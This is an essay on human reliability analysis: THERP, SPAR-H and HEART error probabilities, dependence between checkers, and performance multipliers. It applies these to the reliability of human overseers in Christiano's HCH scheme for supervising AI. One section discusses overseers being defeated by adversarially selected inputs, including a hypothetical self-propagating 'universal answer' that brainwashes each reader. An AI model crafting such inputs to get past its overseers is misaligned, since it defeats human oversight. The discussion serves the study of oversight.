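# Human error probabilities and the failure rate of careful overseers

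## Human error probabilities and the question about overseers

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the branch of safety engineering in which analysts predict which errors people can make in a task and how likely each one is. The result is usually a number, such as 3 errors in 1,000 attempts. Engineers developed the methods for weapons assembly and nuclear power plants, where the task might be to close a valve or read a gauge.

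Researchers who think about supervising AI systems could also use human error probabilities. Some of their proposals rely on a careful person, the overseer, to answer questions on which the rest of the system depends, and a large enough system could need a billion answers. Safety engineering can provide a rough estimate of how often the overseer will fail on ordinary questions. It offers much less help with questions that somebody has chosen because they make the overseer fail, and these cause most of the difficulty.

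### Why engineers put numbers on human error

The demand for human error probabilities came from plant risk models. To estimate how likely a serious accident is, engineers lay it out as a series of events with two possible outcomes each, such as whether a pump starts or whether an operator switches to the reserve supply. They assign a probability of failure to each event and combine the probabilities to get the chance of each final outcome. This is called probabilistic risk assessment. Boring (2012) points out in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* that engineering knowledge alone will usually give the probability for a pump. For the operator, someone has to estimate the chance of human failure before the calculation can be completed. Simon French of Manchester Business School describes how early analysts treated people like any other component in the system and traced the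 consequences of a human failure through the same fault diagrams.

The first formal method came from Alan Swain, a psychologist at Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. He presented an early version of his Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, at a Human Factors Society symposium in November 1962. Through the 1960s he and his colleagues collected error data, mainly to support the assembly of nuclear weapons. By 1975 he had applied the method to nuclear power for WASH-1400, a federal study of reactor safety. The final version appeared in a handbook for nuclear plants in 1983, four years after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Dozens of methods have followed (a 2009 review counted 39), and Boring regards all of them as either refinements of THERP or attempts to fix its shortcomings.

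These methods produce error probabilities in a fairly stable range. Boring puts the bottom at 1 in 100,000, for highly reliable actions, and the top at 1.0, where failure is certain. Nominal values for skilled actions, the rates analysts start from before adjusting for factors such as stress and time pressure, are around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Whether these nominal values can be applied to overseers depends on what the numerator and denominator of the rate are.

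### Errors over opportunities

The basic quantity is the human error probability, or HEP: the probability that a person makes an error when performing a given task once. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the draft of the 1983 handbook, say that the most useful evidence for it is a plain count:

HEP = (number of errors of a given type) / (number of opportunities for that error)

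They apply the term to any estimate, however, including one that an expert arrives at by judgement, because counts of this sort are scarce.

One of the real counts comes from a file card at Sandia. Rigby (1967), in *The Sandia Human Error Rate Bank (SHERB)*, describes the laboratory's collection of error rates, which was then a small number of cards in a small box. The card covers electrical connectors in nuclear weapons. Between January 1960 and August 1961, inspectors examined 12,587 connectors and found 51 defects: 19 connectors had bent pins, 12 lacked parts, 11 had external damage and 9 did not mate properly. So the error rate is 51 / 12,587, or about 0.004. The rate for bent pins alone is 0.0015.

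Both figures are rates per connector, but an analyst could have counted opportunities for error differently. Suppose, for illustration, that a connector has twenty pins and that each of the 19 bad ones had a single bent pin. Then the rate per pin is about 1 in 13,000. If a weapon has a hundred connectors, the same inspection implies about 0.4 defects per weapon. The assemblers' skill is the same in both cases. Rigby criticized factory reports for this problem. He said that the number of soldering errors per finished unit means little without the number of soldering points in the unit, and he thought data without a good denominator were essentially useless for estimating probabilities.

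The choice of what to count in the numerator is just as open. The inspectors recorded defects that would limit how well the connection worked. If an assembler bent a pin and then straightened it, the pin would presumably not be counted, although the assembler made a mistake. Swain and Guttmann define a human error as an action outside the limits of acceptability set by the system's requirements, and they don't use the term to assign blame. By their definition, spilling coffee in the control room is an error even if the coffee misses the control board.

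A second example shows how far apart two error rates for the same work can be. Swain's *Human Error Quantification*, the symposium record that Sandia issued in April 1963, includes a talk by James Altman of the American Institute for Research. Altman's group wanted error rates for "behaviours", single steps such as throwing a particular switch to the "on" position. Earlier field studies suggested that the chance of one or more human errors in a military mission with men and machines was about 0.13. The missions most like those Altman was interested in averaged 50 behaviours per operator, so he divided 0.13 by 50 and got 0.0026 per behaviour. A reader could think the operators rather unreliable or very good, depending on whether they saw only the rate per mission or only the rate per behaviour.

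HRA has no agreed rule for how finely to divide a task, as Boring acknowledges. This matters for the overseer because answering a hard question is much more like flying the mission than throwing the switch. A person who spends a day on a problem reads, calculates, remembers, compares and decides many times. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 for a skilled action might describe one of those steps, but it doesn't necessarily describe the whole day's work.

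### HCH, or consulting copies of oneself

The idealised overseer that raises the question most sharply comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano, a researcher in that field, named the idea in January 2016, after writing about many variants of it. *Humans Consulting HCH*, the version he later posted under his forum name (paulfchristiano, 2018), describes an imaginary man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The whole process is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Below, a consultation means one copy of Hugh receiving one question and returning one answer.

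If every copy passes his question on unchanged, the tower never ends and nobody does any work. Vaniver, a commenter under the post, explained how Hugh can do better. Suppose Hugh can't prove a mathematical conjecture, but sees that he could if he had three smaller results, or lemmas. He asks the machine about each lemma separately. The copy who gets the first lemma either proves it or splits it again, and the copies pass their proofs back up until the Hugh at the top can put them together.

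The number of consultations grows very fast. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what HCH could achieve if each person had one day to think and could put ten questions to the level below, with ten levels in all. A full tree of that shape contains about 1.1 billion consultations. paulfchristiano guessed that this might be roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. (cousin_it was one of them, and objected that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.)

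Nobody can build HCH as defined, but it serves as a target for systems people might build, such as an algorithm that predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. It is a clean test case for error rates because the imitation is perfect by definition, so any error in the tree comes from a copy of the human and not from a fault in the machine. Christiano hopes that the practical versions would stay in line with the human's considered judgement, provided the human is suitably prudent and wise. An HEP would have to express roughly how prudent a person can be on the billionth question.

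### What it means for an overseer to fail

It is clear when a valve has failed, because an engineer can say which position is wrong. Open questions have no comparable written standard for when an answer is wrong, and people who worry about overseers failing mean at least three different things by it. Suppose a copy of Hugh has to say whether a footbridge will carry a certain load.

Hugh may make a slip. He knows how to do the calculation but writes 1,020 instead of 1,200, and approves a bridge he would have rejected. Rates from HRA fit this case best. Boring notes that THERP focuses heavily on errors of omission, such as skipping a step in a procedure, and the connector count covers similar errors, such as bent pins and missing parts. Hugh would agree that he had made a mistake if somebody pointed it out, so a second look has a fair chance of catching it.

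He may instead reach a considered but wrong judgement. He does the arithmetic perfectly and checks it twice, but he is mistaken about how the material behaves in the cold. Swain and Guttmann count as an "intentional error" any incorrect act that the operator believes is correct or better than the prescribed way. One of their examples is an operator who deliberately loosens the settings on safety equipment because management has punished people for shutting the reactor down needlessly. So misjudgement falls within the definition of an HEP, but its rate is harder to estimate because it depends on what the person believes and what he is asked. Asking the same man again also helps little. In HCH the checkers are further copies of Hugh, and they start out with the same view about the cold.

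Hugh may also stop cooperating with the person asking. Something in the question, or in an answer that came up from below, may persuade him to write whatever serves some other end. The clearest example comes from cousin_it, who wondered whether HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Every copy would then pass the message on, and the arrangement would still fit the definition of HCH, since each copy would be answering as Hugh would after reading it. paulfchristiano accepted that the definition can allow more than one solution if the chain of questions never ends, and said that ruling out a bad one would take work. If the chain does end, the copies at the bottom answer without help, so some copy would have to write the message first, or it would have to arrive with the question.

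The engineering figures don't apply here at all. Swain and Guttmann exclude malevolent behaviour from the start and consider only "people who intend to do the correct thing but sometimes fail in this intent". Whether that includes Hugh after a bad argument has persuaded him is debatable, since he may still mean well, but it makes little practical difference. A count of bent pins contains no information about how easily the assembler could be talked into sabotage, and an assembler with a very low rate of slips could be easy or hard to persuade.

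### Ordinary inputs and adversarial ones

An error rate is an average over some mix of inputs and conditions. We call that mix the ordinary distribution, μ. For a pharmacist who reads prescriptions, μ might be all the prescriptions she receives in a year, mostly for familiar drugs at familiar doses, with some in bad handwriting and some read on busy afternoons. If she misreads 2 in 1,000, that is her error rate over μ, and it is a sensible forecast for next year as long as next year's prescriptions are much like this year's.

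An adversarial input is one that someone, or some search process, has chosen because it makes the person checking it fail. For example, a forger might know which details this pharmacist checks and write a prescription that satisfies all of them. An input can also be adversarial without anyone intending it. If a program generates ten thousand variants of a document and keeps the one that most readily wins approval, that variant may well be one the reader approves by mistake. The figure of 2 in 1,000 doesn't apply to the forged prescription or the selected document, because neither was drawn from μ in the usual way.

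The founders of HRA ran into a mild form of this problem at once. When Altman's group turned to laboratory experiments for error rates, they found an average of about 0.32 per behaviour, against the 0.0026 they had worked out for the field. According to Altman, the experimenters had apparently designed their studies to produce many errors so that they could make statistical comparisons without running an excessive number of trials. To correct for this, his group multiplied every laboratory estimate by 0.008145, the ratio of the two averages. The correction is crude, and the field figure was itself only a rough estimate divided by fifty. Still, the laboratory rate was about 120 times the field rate, even though the experimenters weren't trying to defeat their subjects.

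## How THERP builds an error rate from the steps of a task

Altman's group divided the error rate for a whole mission to get a rate per step. An analyst who uses THERP does the reverse, finding a rate for each step and combining them into a rate for the task. Most of what follows comes from the worked examples in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), which contains the instructions that go with the final edition of Swain and Guttmann's handbook.

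The longest of these is an invented emergency. About an hour after a small leak opens in a reactor's cooling system, the operators have already worked out what is wrong and taken the immediate actions. They must now follow the rest of a written emergency procedure, which requires them to keep pressure and temperature within limits, start cooling the plant down, and switch the pumps to another water supply when a storage tank runs low. Bell and Swain want to know how likely the operators are to make a mistake that matters.

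### Dividing the procedure into steps

The analyst visits the plant and has an operator talk her through the procedure until she can carry it out herself, or at least follow everything he does. Much of what she learns isn't in the written procedure. At Bell and Swain's plant, an instruction to "verify" that a valve is open means the operator should check it and open it if it's closed. The operators also know the cooldown procedure so well that they wouldn't look it up.

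She then lists every action in a table, with the equipment, its location and the errors she thinks likely. Besides errors of omission, she looks for errors of commission, where the operator does a step wrongly, such as misreading a dial, picking the wrong switch or turning the right switch the wrong way.

Bell and Swain mostly answer the earlier question of how finely to divide a task by following the operator's own sense of what belongs together. In the example, four valve switches appear in a single instruction and sit side by side on the panel. The operator will remember all four or forget all four, so the table has one omission for the group. Coloured tape marks the group off from its neighbours, which makes it hard to pick the wrong switch. But a very similar switch sits right next to the fourth, so the analyst adds one selection error, for the fourth switch only.

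Bell and Swain find 27 possible errors for the control room operators, but they seldom consider actions the operators weren't asked to take. The analyst records that an operator may pick a wrong switch, but doesn't usually work out which switch or how it would affect the plant.

The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram that forks at each possible error. At the top fork, the left branch means the operator remembers to watch the pressure and temperature, and the right branch means he forgets. The left branch leads to a second fork, for misreading the pressure. The probability at each fork is conditional on the outcomes of the forks above it. Bell and Swain extend the tree only along the path where everything has gone right so far, because a single failure counts as a failure of the system.

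To get the probability of a path, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along it. To get the total probability of failure, she adds up the paths that end in failure. If the errors have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the total is

p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃ + …

which is the same as one minus the probability that every step goes right. In a simpler example, an operator has to restore a pump to service after a test. There are three things he might forget, each with a probability of 0.003. The chance that he forgets at least one is 1 − 0.997³, or about 0.009.

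In their 2009 course slides for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, Kelly and Boring note that analysts now use other diagrams more often than Swain's trees, though the trees show the order of events better. The arithmetic is much the same either way.

The engineers who model the plant decide which errors do it no serious harm. In the coolant example, they dismissed 16 of the 27 errors. They set aside two more for separate study because of the Three Mile Island accident, which left nine.

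### Looking up the nominal rates

Chapter 20 of the handbook is a collection of tables with a nominal HEP for each type of error. The analyst looks for the description closest to her step. What has to match is the behaviour, so an entry can fit a step very well even if the equipment is quite different. These are six of the entries that Bell and Swain use:

| Error | Nominal HEP | Uncertainty bounds |
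|---|---|---|
| Omitting a step from a written list of more than ten, when the operator ticks off each step properly | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.009 |
| Omitting a step from such a list when there are no boxes to tick | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.03 |
| Misreading a number on an analog meter | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.009 |
| Misreading a number on a chart recorder | 0.006 | 0.002 to 0.018 |
| Choosing the wrong switch among lookalikes that differ only in their labels | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.009 |
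| Failing, as a checker, to notice that a switch is in the wrong position | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.25 |

The bounds come from an "error factor" printed beside each rate, 5 for the checker and 3 for the other entries here. The analyst divides the nominal rate by this factor to get the lower bound and multiplies by it to get the upper bound. Swain and Guttmann treat the nominal rate as the median of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of high values, and the bounds as its 5th and 95th percentiles.

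Because of the skew, the mean is higher than the median. Kelly and Boring tell analysts to convert the median to the mean before they put a rate into a plant risk model. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor)/1.645. The conversion raises the rate by about 25% for an error factor of 3 and multiplies it by about 2.7 for an error factor of 10. So a rate with wide bounds adds more to the estimated risk than a rate with the same median and narrow bounds.

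Most of these numbers are extrapolations from tasks outside nuclear plants that call for similar behaviour, according to Bell and Swain, and few are counts of nuclear operators' mistakes. Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, described the data as "derived". Bell and Swain tell analysts to use better data if they can find any. The bounds are judgements. Bell and Swain say that the bounds aren't statistical confidence limits and that nobody has validated the models in the strict sense.

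The entry for turning a two-position switch the wrong way shows how much judgement can go into one number. According to the handbook, operators do this so rarely that an analyst could use a probability of zero, but the suggested value for risk studies is 0.0001 because somebody will occasionally have left the switch in the wrong position already. Bell and Swain use 0.001, the upper bound, in their example so that the error stays in the tree. That change is only for teaching purposes, but even 0.0001 relies much more on judgement than a real count like the one for Sandia's connectors does.

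### Adjusting for the conditions

The nominal rates assume fairly good working conditions. The plant is running normally, the operators are qualified and have at least six months' experience, nobody is wearing protective clothing, the lighting and noise are tolerable, and management is about as strict as the industry average. If the real conditions are different, the analyst has two main ways to adjust the rates.

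She can move a rate within its bounds. For example, if the labels at a plant are unusually hard to read, she raises the rate for picking the wrong control towards its upper bound. There is no formula for how far to raise it, and Bell and Swain want a specialist in human performance to decide. The Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* (2026), a guide for the same kind of work, contains a similar warning that the methods may look straightforward but take significant expertise to apply credibly.

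The analyst can also multiply an error rate to account for stress. Operators following an emergency procedure are under moderately high stress, and for experienced people the handbook's multiplier is 2 for step-by-step actions, such as turning a switch, and 5 for "dynamic" tasks, where the operator has to keep track of several things or make decisions as he goes. In the coolant example, the chance of forgetting a written step rises from 0.01 to 0.02. Reading the chart recorder counts as dynamic because it is part of a continuous watch on the reactor, so its error rate rises from 0.006 to 0.03. One operator has to leave the control room in protective clothing to work on the valves. His error rates double once for the stress and again for the heat and discomfort, from 0.01 to 0.04. Bell and Swain admit that some analysts may find this too cautious.

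Bad equipment can also add errors to the list. In the pump test, the estimate of 0.009 assumes that two of the valves have neighbouring switches that are easy to tell from the rest. Bell and Swain then suppose that the switches are far apart and surrounded by similar ones, and that a third valve, which the operator turns by hand, has an unclear label and tends to stick. The operator is as capable as before, but the tree grows from 3 forks to 10 and the chance of failure rises to about 0.03.

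### When a second person depends on the first

So far the method treats each operator as if he worked alone. In the coolant emergency, a second operator is in the control room and might notice that the first has misread the chart. If each misreads it with probability 0.03 and their errors are independent, both will misread it with probability 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009.

Bell and Swain instead judge that the second man will catch about half of the first man's errors, because he is on the telephone to the colleague at the valves and mostly trusts the first man to get the readings right. The chance that an error gets past both is then about 0.015, 17 times the figure for independent errors.

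THERP has five levels of dependence for such cases. N is the probability that the second person would fail if he worked independently of the first. For each level, the table shows the probability that he fails if the first person has failed, and the probability that both fail if N and the first person's probability of failure are both 0.003.

| Level of dependence | Second person's probability of failure | Value at N = 0.003 | Both fail |
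|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.003 | 0.000009 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.053 | 0.00016 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.145 | 0.00044 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.0015 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.003 |

Each of the three formulas in the middle is a weighted average of two situations. In one of them the second person does his own work and fails with probability N. In the other he simply goes along with the first and is certain to fail. Going along has a weight of 1/20 at low dependence, 1/7 at moderate and 1/2 at high. (For rates of 0.01 or less, Bell and Swain let analysts skip the formulas and use 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5.)

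This means the second person can't reduce the chance of failure by more than a factor of 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate or 2 at high, however small N is. A superb checker who trusts his colleague half the time catches barely more errors than an average checker who does the same.

This is also why the assumed level of dependence usually matters more than the rate in the handbook. The bounds on a rate of 0.003 are a factor of 3 in either direction, but an analyst who assumes independence when dependence is high will understate the chance of a double failure by a factor of about 170. A manager who wants to improve on the 0.0015 in the table could train both people until each errs a tenth as often, which would lower the figure to 0.00015. He could get almost the same result, 0.00016, without improving their skill by reducing the dependence from high to low, perhaps by having the second person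 take his own reading before he hears the first one's.

The gap widens with every person added. Three independent people, each with an error rate of 0.003, would all fail about 27 times in a billion. If each has high dependence on the one before, all three would fail about 750,000 times in a billion. An analyst would have to assume complete or nearly complete dependence for the copies of Hugh in HCH, because they share one another's mistaken beliefs. Under complete dependence, shown in the bottom row of the table, the second person adds no protection.

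Yet the level of dependence is largely a matter of opinion. Bell and Swain say there are no fixed rules for choosing it. They advise the analyst to ask first whether the two actions are entirely unrelated or whether one causes the other. If neither is true, she chooses low when the actions are much closer to independence, high when they are very close to complete dependence, and moderate when she can't say either. For crews, the handbook suggests high dependence between two control-room operators and low to moderate dependence between the operators and their supervisor.

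Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, criticize the levels because they don't cover the possible values consistently. In the table, when N = 0.003, no level puts the second person's probability of failure between 0.003 and 0.053, or between 0.50 and 1. The model also leaves out negative dependence, where one failure makes the next less likely. For example, an operator who has just had a scare may read the next dial twice. An analyst who expects this has to estimate the effect another way.

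Some guidance tries to limit the effect of a wrong guess by setting a minimum for the probability that several human failures happen together. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) found no consensus on how to set or use such a minimum, though some documents put it at 1 in a million. They suggest it may originally have been meant only to make analysts stop at a very low figure and look for dependence they had missed, but many users have read it as an absolute limit. The first reading seems more sensible, because a calculated probability of 27 in a billion that three colleagues in one room all fail is much better evidence that the analyst missed something than that the colleagues are that reliable.

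### Alarms, checkers and signatures

Analysts usually consider recovery last to save work. If a human error contributes little to the plant's risk even when nobody catches it, they don't need to work out who might catch it.

With the adjustments for stress and for the second operator, the nine errors that matter in the coolant emergency give a failure probability of about 0.082. Bell and Swain then consider an alarm that sounds when the storage tank runs low, which may remind operators who have forgotten to watch it. They assume that ten alarms are sounding by then, and the handbook's probability of failing to respond to any one of ten is 0.05. The alarm cuts the chance of forgetting the tank from about 0.01 to 0.0005, but the total failure probability falls only to 0.073 because the alarm doesn't affect the other eight errors.

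The largest errors on the list are misreading the chart recorder and misreading a graph of pressure against temperature. If the plant replaced the recorder with a digital display and redrew the graph to be easier to read, the total would fall to about 0.042. Bell and Swain include this kind of comparison as an optional step called sensitivity analysis, which is one of the better uses of the method. The ranking of errors could be useful even to somebody who doubts the total.

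Another of their examples shows how to credit a human checker. Once a month an operator tests a standby diesel generator, and at the end he has to leave it set to start automatically. He has a written procedure with a space to initial each step. There are three ways for him to forget the last setting:

- He doesn't use the procedure (0.05) and forgets the step (0.05). This path has a probability of 0.0025.
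- He uses the procedure but doesn't initial the steps properly (0.95 × 0.5), and forgets the step (0.01). This gives 0.00475.
- He uses the procedure properly (0.95 × 0.5) and forgets the step anyway (0.003). This gives 0.0014.

The sum is about 0.009. More than half of it comes from the second path, which depends on the handbook's assumption that operators who have a checklist will misuse it half the time. Bell and Swain say that an analyst who finds strict management at a plant could use a much lower figure, and one who finds very poor management might need a higher one.

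The supervisor is now supposed to send a second operator to check the switch. The supervisor may forget to send the operator (0.01), the operator may forget to go (0.001), or the operator may look at a switch in the wrong position and fail to notice (0.05). The check therefore fails with a probability of 0.06. Adding it cuts the probability that the generator ends up in the wrong setting by a factor of 17, from 0.009 to 0.009 × 0.06, or about 0.0005.

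Most of the 0.06 comes from the checker looking at the switch without noticing that it is wrong. That rate is very high for such a simple task, and Bell and Swain explain that the checker strongly expects the switch to be right and so tends to see it that way. This effect resembles dependence, but here it enters as an ordinary rate from the tables. They also warn that checkers ordinarily do worse than this one, who has a spoken order from his supervisor to do a single thing.

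The timing of the check also matters. Suppose nobody checks the switch on the day, but somebody inspects the generator halfway through the month and also has a 0.05 chance of missing the error. A wrong setting then lasts at least 360 hours, and another 360 with a probability of 0.05, which averages 378 hours out of 720. The chance that the generator is unavailable when the plant needs it falls only from 0.009 to 0.005, because any wrong setting has already lasted half the month before the inspection.

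In the pump test, a supervisor signs the form when the operator has finished, but Bell and Swain give no credit for this. The signature shows that he has approved the recorded flow rate and seen the operator's signature, but he hasn't looked at the valves. They add that some plants wrongly count the signature as a verification of the test.

### SPAR-H and the higher rate for diagnosis

A full THERP analysis can involve dozens of possible errors for one emergency, and analysts have developed shorter methods. SPAR-H (2005) is a simplified descendant of THERP that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst decides whether a task requires diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it), action (carrying out something already decided), or both, instead of searching tables of switches and meters. The nominal HEP is 0.01 for diagnosis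 and 0.001 for action, and the analyst adds the two if the task involves both.

She then rates the conditions on eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes (such as supervision and communication). Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 when the condition is ordinary. If stress doubles the error rate for a diagnosis and complexity multiplies it by five, the rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1. When one failure may lead to another, SPAR-H uses the same five dependence formulas as THERP.

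The tenfold difference between the two base rates fits what psychologists say about the work involved. Kelly and Boring use a scale from Jens Rasmussen that runs from skilled behaviour, which takes almost no conscious control, through following rules to solving new problems. Someone who turns a familiar switch is near the skilled end, and he often sees at once if he has turned it the wrong way. Someone who meets a fault he has no rule for has to build a mental picture of the plant, and if that picture is wrong, he can carry out every later step perfectly and still make things worse.

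The evidence is thinner for diagnosis too. Most of the rates in the handbook are for actions that follow rules, and Bell and Swain had relatively little information about errors of interpretation or decision. For these they refer analysts to a separate model, in which the chance that the whole control-room crew has failed to diagnose the fault depends on the time since a compelling sign of trouble. Their coolant example leaves out diagnosis errors by assuming that the crew has understood the emergency correctly. An overseer with a hard question can't make that assumption, because most of his job is working out what is going on.

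## How HEART rates whole tasks, and its use in air traffic control

In 1985 Jerry Williams, who worked for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, first proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, in which the analyst gives a whole task a single error rate instead of dividing it up. *A data-based method for assessing and reducing human error* (Williams, 1988) presents HEART as a way for engineers to improve a design as well as to estimate how often people will fail. British nuclear plants adopted it in the early 1990s, and analysts have since used it for railways, radiotherapy and the transport of radioactive material.

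The analyst picks the best-fitting task description from a short list and takes the nominal error rate beside it. She then decides which harmful conditions are present, and how strongly, and multiplies the rate by a factor for each.

### Choosing the type of task

The list has eight descriptions and a fallback for tasks that fit none of them. The rates below come from *Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, 2006), a review of methods that NASA might use.

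| Type | Task | Nominal HEP | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.97 |
| B | Moving a system to a new state, or back to its original one, in a single attempt with no supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| C | A complex task that takes a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
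| D | A fairly simple task, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| E | A routine, highly practised, rapid task that takes relatively little skill | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
| F | Moving a system to a new state, or back to its original one, by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008 to 0.007 |
| G | A completely familiar, well-designed, highly practised routine task that comes up several times an hour. The person is highly trained, experienced and motivated, works to the highest standards, knows what a failure would mean and has time to correct an error, but has no significant job aids | 0.0004 | 0.00008 to 0.009 |
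| H | Responding correctly to a system command, with an automated or additional supervisory system that interprets the state of the system accurately | 0.00002 | 0.000006 to 0.0009 |
| I | Any task that fits none of these descriptions | 0.03 | 0.008 to 0.11 |

Types B and F describe almost the same job, but the procedures and checking in type F make its nominal error rate nearly 90 times lower.

The rates for very reliable work are the least certain. Type G's nominal rate is about an eighth of type F's, but its upper bound is higher, at 0.009 compared with 0.007. The upper bound for type H is 45 times its nominal rate, while the upper bound for type A is less than twice its nominal rate.

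The choice of type can easily affect the result more than any later step in the analysis. Suppose a technician recalibrates a gauge she knows well. She has a written procedure, but she is in a hurry. An analyst could defend type F (0.003), type E (0.02) or type D (0.09), and the highest is 30 times the lowest. Chandler and colleagues rate HEART's reproducibility as low for this reason, and its sensitivity as high because a small change in how someone describes the task can move it to another type.

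### Multiplying for the conditions

The nominal rates assume perfect conditions, whereas THERP's handbook assumes fairly good ones. A HEART analyst can therefore only adjust a rate upwards. Williams listed 38 error-producing conditions and gave each a maximum effect, the most by which it should multiply the error rate. He also suggested a remedy for each. These are the nine strongest:

| Condition | Maximum effect | Remedy |
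|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with a situation that seldom arises | ×17 | Simulate rare situations in training and teach their consequences |
| Shortage of time | ×11 | Keep sensitive decisions away from the clock |
| Low signal-to-noise ratio, where the important sign is hard to pick out | ×10 | Make strenuous efforts to keep the ratio from falling so low |
| A feature that people can override too easily | ×9 | Fit interlocks, and time-outs that restore the normal setting |
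| Controls or displays that work against people's expectations of place or function | ×8 | Use what ergonomists know about those expectations |
| A mismatch between the operator's picture of the system and the designer's | ×8 | Find out what users expect before designing the system |
| No obvious way to reverse an error | ×8 | Let the operator undo an error with the action that caused it |
| Too much information arriving at once | ×6 | Never have a person monitor more than one channel at a time |
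| A need to unlearn one technique and apply an opposite one | ×6 | Avoid new techniques that rest on an opposing philosophy |

Low morale and ill health are at the weak end, each with a maximum effect of 1.2. Williams's remedies include making systems respond within four seconds and letting nobody spend more than an hour at a stretch on observation that demands high reliability.

A condition is seldom present at its worst, so the analyst also judges what share of the maximum effect applies. The full formula is

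HEP = nominal HEP × [(E₁ − 1)P₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1)P₂ + 1] × …

where E is a condition's maximum effect and P, between 0 and 1, is the share of it that she thinks is present. If P is 0, the condition's factor is 1 and the rate doesn't change. If P is 1, the factor is E. A shortage of time that she rates as half the worst case gives (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1, or 6.

### An operator and a bypass

In a standard example, a plant operator has to isolate a bypass route, which carries flow around part of the plant. He is fairly inexperienced, usually doesn't follow the correct procedure and doesn't know what hazards this creates. He is in the seventh hour of his shift, and there is talk that the plant will close. The local managers want to keep it open even though it badly needs maintenance. Somebody may check his work at any time.

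The analyst chooses type F, with a nominal rate of 0.003, and finds five conditions:

| Condition | Maximum effect | Share present | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| A technique to unlearn | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misperception of risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The factors multiply to about 90, so the probability of failure rises from 0.003 to about 0.27.

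The largest factor depends on the analyst's judgement that the operator's habit is a full case of a technique he must unlearn. The description of the job doesn't settle this, because he might just be careless about a procedure he can easily follow when he tries. If the analyst lowers that share from 1.0 to 0.5, the result falls to 0.16. A share of 0.2 gives 0.09, and dropping the condition gives 0.045, a sixth of the original figure. A more optimistic analyst who halved all five shares would get 0.055.

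The choice of type F is also questionable, because it describes someone who follows procedures and this operator usually doesn't. Another analyst might therefore choose type B and start at 0.26, which is almost the figure the first analyst reached after applying all five factors. Multiplying 0.26 by the same factors would give about 24. A probability can't exceed 1, so analysts have to cap the result there.

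An analyst can also count one problem twice. The formula is only right if the conditions act independently, but this man probably misjudges the risk because he is inexperienced. If the analyst decided that the factor for inexperience already covered his misjudgement, the result would fall from 0.27 to 0.08.

Comparing the conditions is more useful than calculating the total. Changing the procedure so that he had nothing to unlearn would divide the error rate by 6, while raising his morale could cut it by only about a tenth. The comparison still depends on the shares, but they would have to change a great deal before raising morale reduced errors more.

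### Thirty years of new evidence

Williams based his multipliers on published experiments and epidemiological studies, but he never released the full database. In 1988 he acknowledged that this was partly why the nuclear industry was withholding its endorsement, and said that nobody should regard his figures as definitive. Much later, he and Julie Bell, of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, compared the multipliers with the research published since.

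For their report on the HEART conditions, *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) assessed some 25,000 papers and used 180. To qualify, a study needed at least ten people in each experimental condition, participants who resembled the working population, and usable counts of errors. They excluded studies that measured only reaction times. For each HEART condition, they looked at how the results clustered and estimated the worst case, using some expert judgement about outliers.

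They kept 32 of the 38 conditions as they were, changed six multipliers and added two new conditions:

| Condition | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep |
| Unnecessary extra team members | 1.03 each | 1.2 |
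| Age, in tasks of recall, recognition and detection | 1.02 | 1.16 for every ten years from 25 to 85 |
| Distraction or interruption | none | 4 |
| Time of day | none | 2.4 |

People are most reliable at about four in the afternoon and least reliable at about three in the morning, a difference of 2.4.

The evidence behind the new values is uneven. The change for age is based on about 15 papers that agree fairly well. For extra team members, Bell and Williams found one relevant study in thirty years, in which people were 1.29 times as likely to fail a driving test when another candidate was in the car. The studies of stress gave multipliers from 1.02 to 2.2. THERP's handbook multiplies error rates by 2 or 5 for moderately high stress, so the revision brings HEART closer to THERP, but the two methods still differ on tasks that require decisions.

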